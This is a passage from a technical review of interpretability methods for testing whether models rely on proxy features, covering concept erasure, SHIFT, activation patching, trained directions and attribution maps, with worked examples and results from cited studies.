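where μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and Σ^(+1/2) is the (pseudo)inverse of Σ^(1/2). From right to left, the formula centres the activations, rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions, uses the projection P to pick out the part that correlates with the proxy, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of removing a single direction is a special case, which applies when the activations are already centred and scaled in this way. If the analyst knows the proxy's value for every case, an "oracle" version of LEACE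 can use it directly. That version is ordinary residualization applied to activations, apart from a constant.

If a model still predicts the target after the proxy is erased, it must have had other information to use. For example, suppose a network stores two numbers for each of the 1,000 radiographs, one for the scanner and one for whether it detects a lesion. Its last layer bases the diagnosis on one or both. LEACE deletes the scanner number. Like residualization, it also removes some genuine signal, by lowering the lesion number on portable images and raising it on fixed-scanner images.

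| What the last layer uses | AUC before erasure | AUC after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Lesion | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Scanner and lesion | 0.90 | 0.70 |

After erasure, the networks that use the lesion still beat chance, so the test correctly shows that they use more than the scanner. But the AUC also falls for the network that uses only the lesion, so a drop is not evidence of reliance on the proxy. Among images from the same scanner, both networks that use the lesion still have an AUC of 0.80.

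The damage would have been much worse if the network had stored only the lesion number. LEACE would have deleted it, because that number correlates with the scanner and the network would have stored nothing else that could separate the two. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs an example in which small covariances with the proxies are enough for LEACE to erase the whole representation. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports a similar problem in image generators, where erasing one object or style noticeably degrades others that the user wanted to keep. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, reduces such losses by preserving the covariance between the activations and the target.

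A model can also keep performing well after erasure because the proxy is still available to it. Suppose an activation is +2 or −2 on portable images and +1 or −1 on fixed-scanner images, with each sign equally common. Its average is zero on both, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but a later layer can recover the scanner perfectly from its absolute value. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore also tests erasure with nonlinear predictors. The model may also have another copy of the proxy. In a transformer, erasing the proxy at one position leaves it intact at others, and later layers can copy it back. Training a nonlinear probe to predict the proxy from later layers' activations after the erasure would reveal either problem.

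Even a clean result shows only that the model can use the lesion. The model may normally rely on the scanner and switch to the lesion only when someone removes the scanner information.

### SHIFT and the gendered words

Linear erasure requires labels for the proxy. SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead asks a person to recognise the proxy inside the model. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as female pronouns. The method has four steps:

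1. Estimate which features have the most effect on a classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect these features and decide which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further with those features removed.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. They used a classifier that told nurses from professors based on activations from a small language model, Pythia-70M. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data but was unrelated to it in the test data. An online post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, repeated the experiment and compared SHIFT with simpler methods. The last column gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

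| Classifier | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 63% | |
| SHIFT, all 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 features from the first stage ablated | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the 45 later features ablated | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93% | |
| Gendered words deleted before training, layer 4 | 86.5% | |
| Gendered words deleted before training, layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
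| Trained on unbiased data | 93% | |

At the first stage, the model has looked up each word but has not yet combined it with its neighbours. Features from that stage can represent little more than individual words, yet removing ten of them achieved most of the improvement. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the text also worked, without any autoencoder. The post concludes that Bias in Bios is too easy a test to show whether SHIFT can remove a subtler proxy.

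The comparison slightly favours word deletion, because its best result came from layer 1, while SHIFT used layer 4. At layer 4, deleting the words gave 86.5%, a little less than SHIFT without further training. A commenter replying to the criticism accepts it but notes that removing the features did stop the classifier from relying on gender, which the experiment could have failed to show. The commenter adds that SHIFT can expose a proxy nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know about gendered words to delete them.

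SHIFT changed what the classifier relied on. The evidence that the repaired classifier uses more than gender comes from its results on the balanced test set, where gender is useless for predicting the label.

### Activation patching

Ablation destroys information. *Activation patching* replaces it with information from another input, so researchers can predict how the output should change as well as whether it should. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use the common form of the method:

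1. Choose a donor input that produces the behaviour of interest, and a recipient input that differs from it in some chosen way. Researchers often call these "clean" and "corrupted".
2. Run the model on the donor and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the recipient and record the output.
4. Run it on the recipient again, but overwrite the activations at one place, such as one layer and one word, with the donor's. Let the later layers finish as usual.
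5. Calculate the normalized effect, using the model's score for the donor's answer in each run:

E = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the donor's score, and 0 means it left the score unchanged. The effect can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

Patching the donor's activations at that place into the recipient tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. The results can differ, for instance when a component is sufficient but unnecessary because a backup component can replace it.

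Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found that a component's direct contribution to a reward model's score poorly predicted the effect of changing that component, which is why such interventions are useful. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and each component adds a calculable amount to the score. Nadaf compared these amounts with the effects of patching the same components in two reward models, using about 695 pairs of better and worse answers. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other.

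### Choosing the donor and the recipient

Patching can only show the effect of something that differs between the two inputs. A test of whether a model uses more than the proxy should therefore use a donor and a recipient that have the same proxy value but differ in the intended feature. A second pair should share the intended feature and differ in the proxy.

In this example with invented numbers, a language model labels messages as urgent or not. The intended feature is the deadline, and the proxy is capital letters. The donor is "PLEASE REPLY BY NOON TODAY", for which the log odds of "urgent" are 3.0. We patch the last word at layer 10 and the first word at layer 4.

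| Recipient | Log odds without patch | After patching last word | E | After patching first word | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLEASE REPLY BY NOON FRIDAY | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Please reply by noon today | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| Please reply by noon Friday | −2.0 | −0.1 | 0.38 | 0.7 | 0.54 |

The first two recipients show that the last word's activations carry mostly the deadline and the first word's carry mostly the capitals. The third recipient differs from the donor in both deadline and capitals. A researcher who used only the third recipient would find the larger effect at the first word and might conclude that the model stores the deadline there.

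The first recipient and the donor are both all in capitals, but the recipient's log odds are 2.0 lower. This difference shows, without any patching, that the model uses more than capitals. If it used only capitals, the two scores would be equal, and E would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. Patching adds information about where the model holds the deadline and whether later layers use it from there.

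The word "today" is itself a proxy for the deadline. A stricter pair would be "THANKS FOR FRIDAY. REPLY BY TODAY" and "THANKS FOR TODAY. REPLY BY FRIDAY", which contain the same words.

Wong and colleagues found that real results can depend just as much on the pair of prompts. They gave two language models simple questions with four lettered options and patched the activations at the line break after an option. In some recipient prompts they had changed the correct option's letter, and in others they had moved its content. In Llama 3.2 3B, copying the full activations to the option with the same letter had an effect of 0.94 when the letters had changed but only 0.18 when the content had moved. Copying them to the option with the same content had an effect of 1.02 when the letters had changed and 0.70 when the content had moved. If they had tested only changed letters, the two ways of matching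 options would have seemed to work about equally well. In Qwen3 8B, matching by letter worked well in both cases (0.72 and 0.91), so the Llama finding doesn't carry over to that model.

In the same study, a probe could predict the model's choice as soon as the model had read the last option. Yet patching the probe's directions had almost no effect at that point, and a large effect only at the last token before the answer. The model may store its choice early and convert it into a letter later. But the probe's few directions may also have missed part of the representation that the model uses, so the weak early effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the early activations.

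### Look-ahead in a chess network

A chess network could choose good moves by recognising familiar patterns on the board or by working out what will happen a few moves later. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used patching to distinguish the two. They studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without the search program that normally explores future positions. The network is a transformer that treats each square the way a language model treats a word, so the researchers could patch one square at a time.

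They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, they made small changes to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Any heuristic that the weaker network had learned should therefore give similar results on both boards in a pair. This is a useful way to match inputs when nobody can list the proxies, although it doesn't control for heuristics that only the stronger network has learned.

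The researchers then patched activations from the changed board into the original one. If Leela looks ahead, the square where a piece will land on the third move (Leela's own second move) should already affect its choice of first move. Patching that square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest reduction among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

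They also found an attention head that often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that one connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, the team blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the rook's landing square, but still let them represent the move itself. Across all piece types, such blocks lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces did little. A probe could also read the third move from the activations.

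A pattern-matching network might also treat the third move's square as important, perhaps because an attack on the king runs through it, but pattern matching makes it harder to explain why the effect depends on which piece will arrive there. The results support look-ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles are unusual. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of them, compared with 47% before the selection, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

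Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

However, look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out Leela's preferred move after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. They repeated the original study's patching and ablation tests on these puzzles and found similar patterns. Leela was still looking ahead, but its late layers favoured safer moves. In most of these puzzles, the correct line sacrificed a piece.

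When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 to make Leela less concerned about the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift also let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. The shift therefore did more than recover answers that the late layers had discarded, so the preference for safety may explain somewhat fewer than 71.7% of the failures. The study still shows that a patch can reveal a real contribution from look-ahead even when something else determines the output.

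### States the model never reaches by itself

A patched state can combine values that never occur together in normal use, and later layers may then respond in ways they otherwise wouldn't. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (November 2025), Grant, Han and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution.

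This is sometimes harmless because later layers ignore the unnatural part. To show how it can mislead, the team built a tiny network in which four activations feed three units. The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. Natural A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none.

The activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and changes the answer to A. However, the patch doesn't supply what the network normally uses to recognise A. Of the units that take these activations as input, only the third is active, and no natural input activates it. It responds here because the last activation is negative, which never happens with natural inputs.

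One control is to measure how far the patched states are from natural ones. Nadaf's library does this and flags patches that are far away and have a large effect. Another is to move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and check whether the effect remains. In the example, it disappears. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A states, and no natural input produces that either. The network would classify it as B, so this control can also reject a patch for the wrong reason.

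It is safer to copy complete activations from real inputs that differ as little as possible. Researchers should also repeat the patch in several contexts. In an extended version of the tiny network, the same patched state produces answer A in one context but a third answer, C, in another context where natural inputs would not produce C. When researchers train the patch itself, they can penalise unnatural states. Grant and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter language model and brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the patch's success rate. They caution that this makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

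### Directions that seem to carry the feature

Researchers often want to patch one direction and not a whole state, because a whole state carries the proxy, the intended feature and much else. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activations are

h′ = h + (v·h_donor − v·h) v.

*Distributed alignment search* trains a direction v so that patching along it changes the output as desired. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can work even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. In their toy network, an input x produces three activations, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third, so it equals x. The first activation varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

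Suppose the donor has input 5, the recipient has input 1, and we patch along the direction that combines the first two activations equally. The recipient's activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the donor's answer, but the patch did not change the third activation, which normally carries the input to the output. Instead, the difference between the donor and recipient in the first activation led the patch to switch on the second.

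The team found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go out and John hands a book to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". It uses the order in which the names first appeared to choose between them. The researchers trained one direction in a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream, which all layers read from and add to. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name was removed by patching along each direction.

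| What they patched | Unimportant layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect later steps | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the unimportant layer, the trained direction seemed to carry the order of the names. When the researchers removed the part of it that could not affect the output, most of the effect disappeared, as it would in the toy network. A direction that the model uses should lose little of its effect when this part is removed, and this was true of the direction in the residual stream.

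In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why patching a trained direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Training that rewards a larger effect will tend to find such a part, whether or not that part represents the feature more cleanly.

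In one example, Qwen2.5 0.5B judged whether a film review was positive. Copying the verb's whole state at layer 10 from a review of the opposite kind had 9% of the effect of swapping the entire review. Copying only a trained direction in that state had 86%. Most of the difference came from changes in how strongly later layers attended to the verb. Across six small models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole state's effect rather than exceed it, the directions nearly matched it.

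Their control is to patch the whole state at the same place and treat any additional effect from patching the direction alone as a product of the training. This would have exposed the direction in GPT-2's unimportant layer, where patching the whole state had a slightly negative effect. But it wouldn't expose the one in the toy network, because patching all three activations also changes the output from 1 to 5. Researchers who rely on a trained direction therefore need both this comparison and the test that removes the part with no influence on the output. Some researchers also disagree about what the toy network shows. Makelov and colleagues note that the misleading direction and the faithful one would swap roles after a change of coordinates, so the distinction depends on knowing which units the model really has.

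### A difference in what the model has to predict

An intervention can be harmless in itself and still mislead when researchers compare its effects on two datasets. In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, examined a common way of arguing that a model does mathematics in its early layers. Researchers disturb the early or the late layers and measure the loss of accuracy on mathematical and ordinary text. They then calculate

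(early loss on maths − early loss on ordinary text) − (late loss on maths − late loss on ordinary text).

Li and colleagues disturbed layers by mixing 20% of their average activations into their output, then tested how well models predicted the token three places ahead in Wikipedia articles and worked solutions to maths problems. The result was positive in all five models, which seems to show that the early layers specialise in mathematics. They then separated the tokens by type in three of these models. The table gives the results in percentage points.

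| Tokens included | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.5 | +4.3 | +4.2 |
| Blank spaces only | +51.8 | +82.2 | +71.6 |
| Everything except blank spaces | −2.5 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| All, in Wikipedia's proportions | −1.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 |

Blank spaces made up 8% to 10% of the tokens the models had to predict in the maths solutions and under 3% in the Wikipedia articles. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at most positions in the maths text, so their accuracy on spaces there rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The early layers seemed important for mathematics only because disturbing the late layers accidentally improved the score.

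Finding the same result in several models didn't rule out the token mix as the cause, because the mix was similar in all of them. The control is to report the result for each token type and recalculate it with the same mix in both datasets. In Gemma, the result stayed slightly positive with Wikipedia's mix because even a few spaces outweighed all the other tokens, so leaving out the suspect token type is also worthwhile.

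Differences other than token type can also matter. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues found a small positive effect for ordinary words one place ahead, which seemed to support specialisation. But the undisturbed models had predicted more of these words correctly in the maths text, so disturbing them could turn more correct predictions into errors there. When they separated the words a model had predicted correctly from those it had not, and gave each group the same weight in both datasets, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero in any of the five models.

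## Attribution maps in vision: what controlled tests found

Ablation and patching test a part of the input or model that a researcher has already chosen. An *attribution map* instead scores every part of an input for how much it supposedly contributed to the prediction. For an image, these are usually pixel scores displayed as a heatmap. Maps are attractive for finding shortcuts because they require no record of the proxy and no retraining.

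### How a map is computed

Let S(x) be a model's score for one class, such as "horse", on image x. The simplest map is the *gradient*, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score changes when pixel i changes slightly. It can miss pixels that matter. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of a mark up to half brightness and then stays level. If the mark is fully bright, changing it slightly has no effect, so the gradient there is zero, even though removing the mark would lower the score.

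*Integrated gradients* avoid this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline image x̄, usually a black one, to the real image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient is positive over the first half of the path, so the mark gets a positive score. The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄).

*Grad-CAM* uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each channel Aᵏ in that layer is a coarse grid showing where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map, max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), shows blurry regions.

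*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share, or relevance, among the units that feed it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, they get 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Variants such as LRP-ε and LRP-αβ treat very small or negative contributions differently.

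*SHAP* averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a model's score for "horse" is 0.1 when the picture has neither a horse nor a photographer's mark, 0.2 with only the horse, 0.6 with only the mark and 0.9 with both. The mark adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.6. The horse's is 0.2. Images have too many pixels to try every order, so practical versions approximate this average.

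People usually infer that the model relies on whatever an attribution map highlights. For example, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) treats a highlighted watermark in the map of a horse picture as confirmation that the network uses the watermark.

### The horse pictures

That example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small local patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

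On one picture, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright mark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a mark, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the mark from a horse picture, and the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the mark had almost no effect on the neural network's output.

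### Cats, dogs and watermarks

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map would also highlight a mark that a model had not learned to associate with a class, which the horse study didn't test. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent white watermark, so the mark was informative. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. On each version, they trained convolutional networks with five random starts on each of five random splits. The table gives the average AUCs.

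| Mark in training | Tested with informative mark | Tested with uninformative mark | Tested without mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the first row had learned the shortcut. If attribution maps show what a model has learned, the mark should stand out mainly in those networks' maps.

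Clark and colleagues made a marked and an unmarked copy of every test picture. They measured the mark's relative importance, which is the average absolute score of the pixels in the marked area divided by the average absolute score over the whole picture. A value of 1 means the marked area is no more important than the rest. The next table shows how much this value rose when they added the mark to cat pictures.

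| Method | Mark informative in training | Mark uninformative | Mark absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| LRP-ε | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.10 | 0.79 | 2.05 |

With every method, the mark stood out in all three settings, and most for networks that had never seen it in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model, gave a rise of 0.72.

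Depending on the method, the presence of the mark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variance in relative importance. Whether the mark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The second figure is low partly because it includes unmarked pictures, for which training made hardly any difference. Based on the published averages and standard errors, it would be about 11% for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ among marked cat pictures alone. Even so, someone looking at a single map could not tell whether the network had learned the shortcut.

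The team also reversed how the files stored brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But adding the mark now lowered the importance of the marked area under Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and under integrated gradients for the two groups of networks that had seen the mark in training. A possible reason for the integrated gradients result is that the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. The baseline is usually all zeros, so a pixel stored as zero gets no importance, whatever the model does with it. In the reversed files zero means white, so the mark's bright pixels have low values and tend to get little importance.

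In a second experiment, the team linked overall lightness to whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle. Again, the importance of lightness depended mainly on how light the test picture was, except with deconvolution. Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps depend much more on visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, than on what the model has learned.

However, the networks trained without the mark did worse when it was present, and worst when it was mostly on dogs, so the mark apparently pushed their scores towards "cat". A map that highlights the mark for these networks may correctly show that it affected the output, even though they had not learned a shortcut. The measure ignores signs, so it can't distinguish a push towards "cat" from a push towards "dog". The study also used only small convolutional networks and did not include plain gradients or Grad-CAM.

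The 2019 conclusion about the horse classifier still holds, because it is based on the edited pictures. Removing and adding the copyright mark changed the classifier's answer, which visual salience alone can't explain. The new study suggests that the highlighted corner would have been weak evidence by itself, since a map might also highlight a mark that a model had never learned to use. The original comparison did include a partial control, a neural network whose map of the same picture did not highlight the mark. But the two classifiers worked very differently and needed different versions of LRP, so their maps may have differed for reasons other than what the classifiers had learned.

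### Suppressor variables

A model can also have a good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the target. Suppose that disease makes a spot on a radiograph 10 units brighter, and that half of all images, among sick and healthy people alike, have a flare that brightens the whole image by 30 units. Let y be 1 for disease and 0 for health, and let g be the flare, either 0 or 30. A model receives two features:

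spot = 10y + g, corner = g.

The best linear model subtracts the corner from the spot, and since spot − corner = 10y, it gives the right answer every time. The corner is a *suppressor variable*, meaning that it contains no information about the disease by itself but lets the model remove the flare from the spot.

For a sick patient whose image has the flare, the spot has a value of 40 and the corner has a value of 30. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give the spot a score of +40 and the corner a score of −30. A map that ignores signs would show the corner as three quarters as important as the spot, so a reader might conclude that the model had learned a shortcut. Blacking out the corner would seem to confirm this, because it would change the model's output from 10 to 40.

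The model uses the corner, but not as a proxy for disease. A baseline given only the corner would do no better than chance. Among people with the same diagnosis, the model's predictions don't depend on the flare, so they satisfy the proxy-free null. Clark and colleagues note that networks trained with an uninformative watermark might use it this way, to recover the picture underneath. Trying to "correct" such a network could make it worse.

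### Earlier warnings

Researchers had known for years that a convincing attribution map may depend little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

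Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights were random. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomised much of the network, but it came from the image itself, because the method multiplies by the pixel values. When the scores kept their plus and minus signs, the correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost at once.

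*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, presents both tests as ways to evaluate attribution methods. A method that passes is sensitive to the weights or labels, but its maps could still be wrong. Failure can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects. One model was trained to recognise the first object and another to recognise the second. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on this task.

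In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images in datasets of hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as reliant on one of these signals if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to that class, and as normal if each signal switched fewer than 10%.

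When the tester knew what to look for, the maps could show that a model relied on the tag or the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. They could also highlight a signal that a normal model didn't use, the same kind of false alarm that Clark and colleagues later found. If the tester had only images without the signal, the maps did not reliably distinguish models that relied on it from normal ones, as expected, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

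The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped people who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only a method that tests a model's sensitivity to a named concept seemed to help, and only for visible signals. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduced a measure that compares the explanations of models with and without the shortcut, and used it to argue that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

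### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these problems have a mathematical cause. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A *complete* method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a *linear* method scores each feature as if it were the only one.

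The user wants to know how the model responds when one feature changes within some range around its present value. The theorems make two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range.
2. The possible models include enough piecewise-linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. For any rule, the worst-case rate of correctly detecting a response and the worst-case rate of correctly clearing a model add up to at most 1.

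Two hypothetical models each take one input, the brightness of a mark, which ranges from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as brightness goes from 0.2 to 0.4, then stays at 1. Model B's output rises to 1 at half brightness and falls back to 0 at full brightness. Completeness requires the mark's score to be 1 for A and 0 for B, but dimming the mark slightly from full brightness would change only B's output.

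The theorems don't apply if the possible models are all linear, and plain gradients still correctly describe infinitely small changes. The theorems also don't address what happens if someone removes a watermark completely, which is the most important question about it. In the example, removal takes the brightness to the baseline and changes the outputs by exactly 1 and 0, as the scores indicate. With several features, however, the scores can fail to predict the effect of removal. If a model answers "horse" whenever it detects either the horse or the mark, and a picture has both, SHAP gives each half the credit, but removing only one doesn't change the answer.

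These are worst-case results, and typical models could be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets. They found that the methods could fail on average too. They recommend running the model many times on altered inputs chosen to answer the specific question.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

The best argument for attribution maps is that they suggest what to test. Nobody had thought of removing the copyright marks from the horse pictures until a map highlighted one. A false alarm does little harm, because researchers can detect it by editing a few pictures.

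Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) to avoid inspecting thousands of maps by eye. It shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted the copyright mark, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also uncovered a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when checking the maps by eye. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

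SpRAy groups maps by position, so a mark that appears in different places may be split across several groups. Hinns and Martens (2025) instead used software to label parts of each picture, such as eyes, mane or watermark, and ranked the parts by their average score (*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*). They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, placing a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures, and tested all the networks on the same marked pictures.

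The watermark ranked high once at least 15% of the zebras in training had it. Accuracy differed little between marked and unmarked test pictures until the share passed 25%. In the most extreme case, the network used only the watermark, and its accuracy was 100% with it and 50% without it. Since the test pictures were the same throughout, salience can't explain why the watermark's rank changed with the training data.

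This seems to conflict with the cat and dog results, where training made little difference. The studies used different data and versions of LRP, but they also handled the signs of the scores differently. Hinns and Martens averaged the scores over each part before removing the sign, so positive and negative scores within a watermark cancelled out. Clark and colleagues removed the signs first, so the scores added up. A watermark with strong scores of mixed sign would therefore look important only in Clark and colleagues' study. Applying both measures to the same networks would show how much this difference matters.

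In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images. They report that this exposed small-patch shortcuts that ordinary attribution maps missed. Such a method might help when the test image doesn't contain the suspicious feature.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways to repair image classifiers that had learned shortcuts. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others, but this only weakly supports attribution maps. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates edited images that would change the classifier's answer and adds them to the training data. Most of the other methods need to know which training images contain the proxy. SpRAy, which the researchers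 used to identify those images, struggled with complex features and with datasets in which very few images broke the link between proxy and target. Images that broke this link were also too rare in the validation data for the researchers to choose reliably between repaired models.

### A control for attribution maps

A map becomes more informative when researchers compare it with the map of a model that has seen the same feature but had no reason to use it as a shortcut:

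1. Train a comparison model of the same type on data in which the suspected proxy is equally common in every class.
2. Add the proxy to a set of test images, and compute maps for both models with and without it. Use the class linked to the proxy and keep the signs.
3. Measure how much the proxy's importance rises in each model, and subtract the comparison model's rise from the other's.
4. Repeat this with several random starts to see how much the maps of identically trained models differ.
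5. Check whether adding or removing the proxy also changes the predictions.

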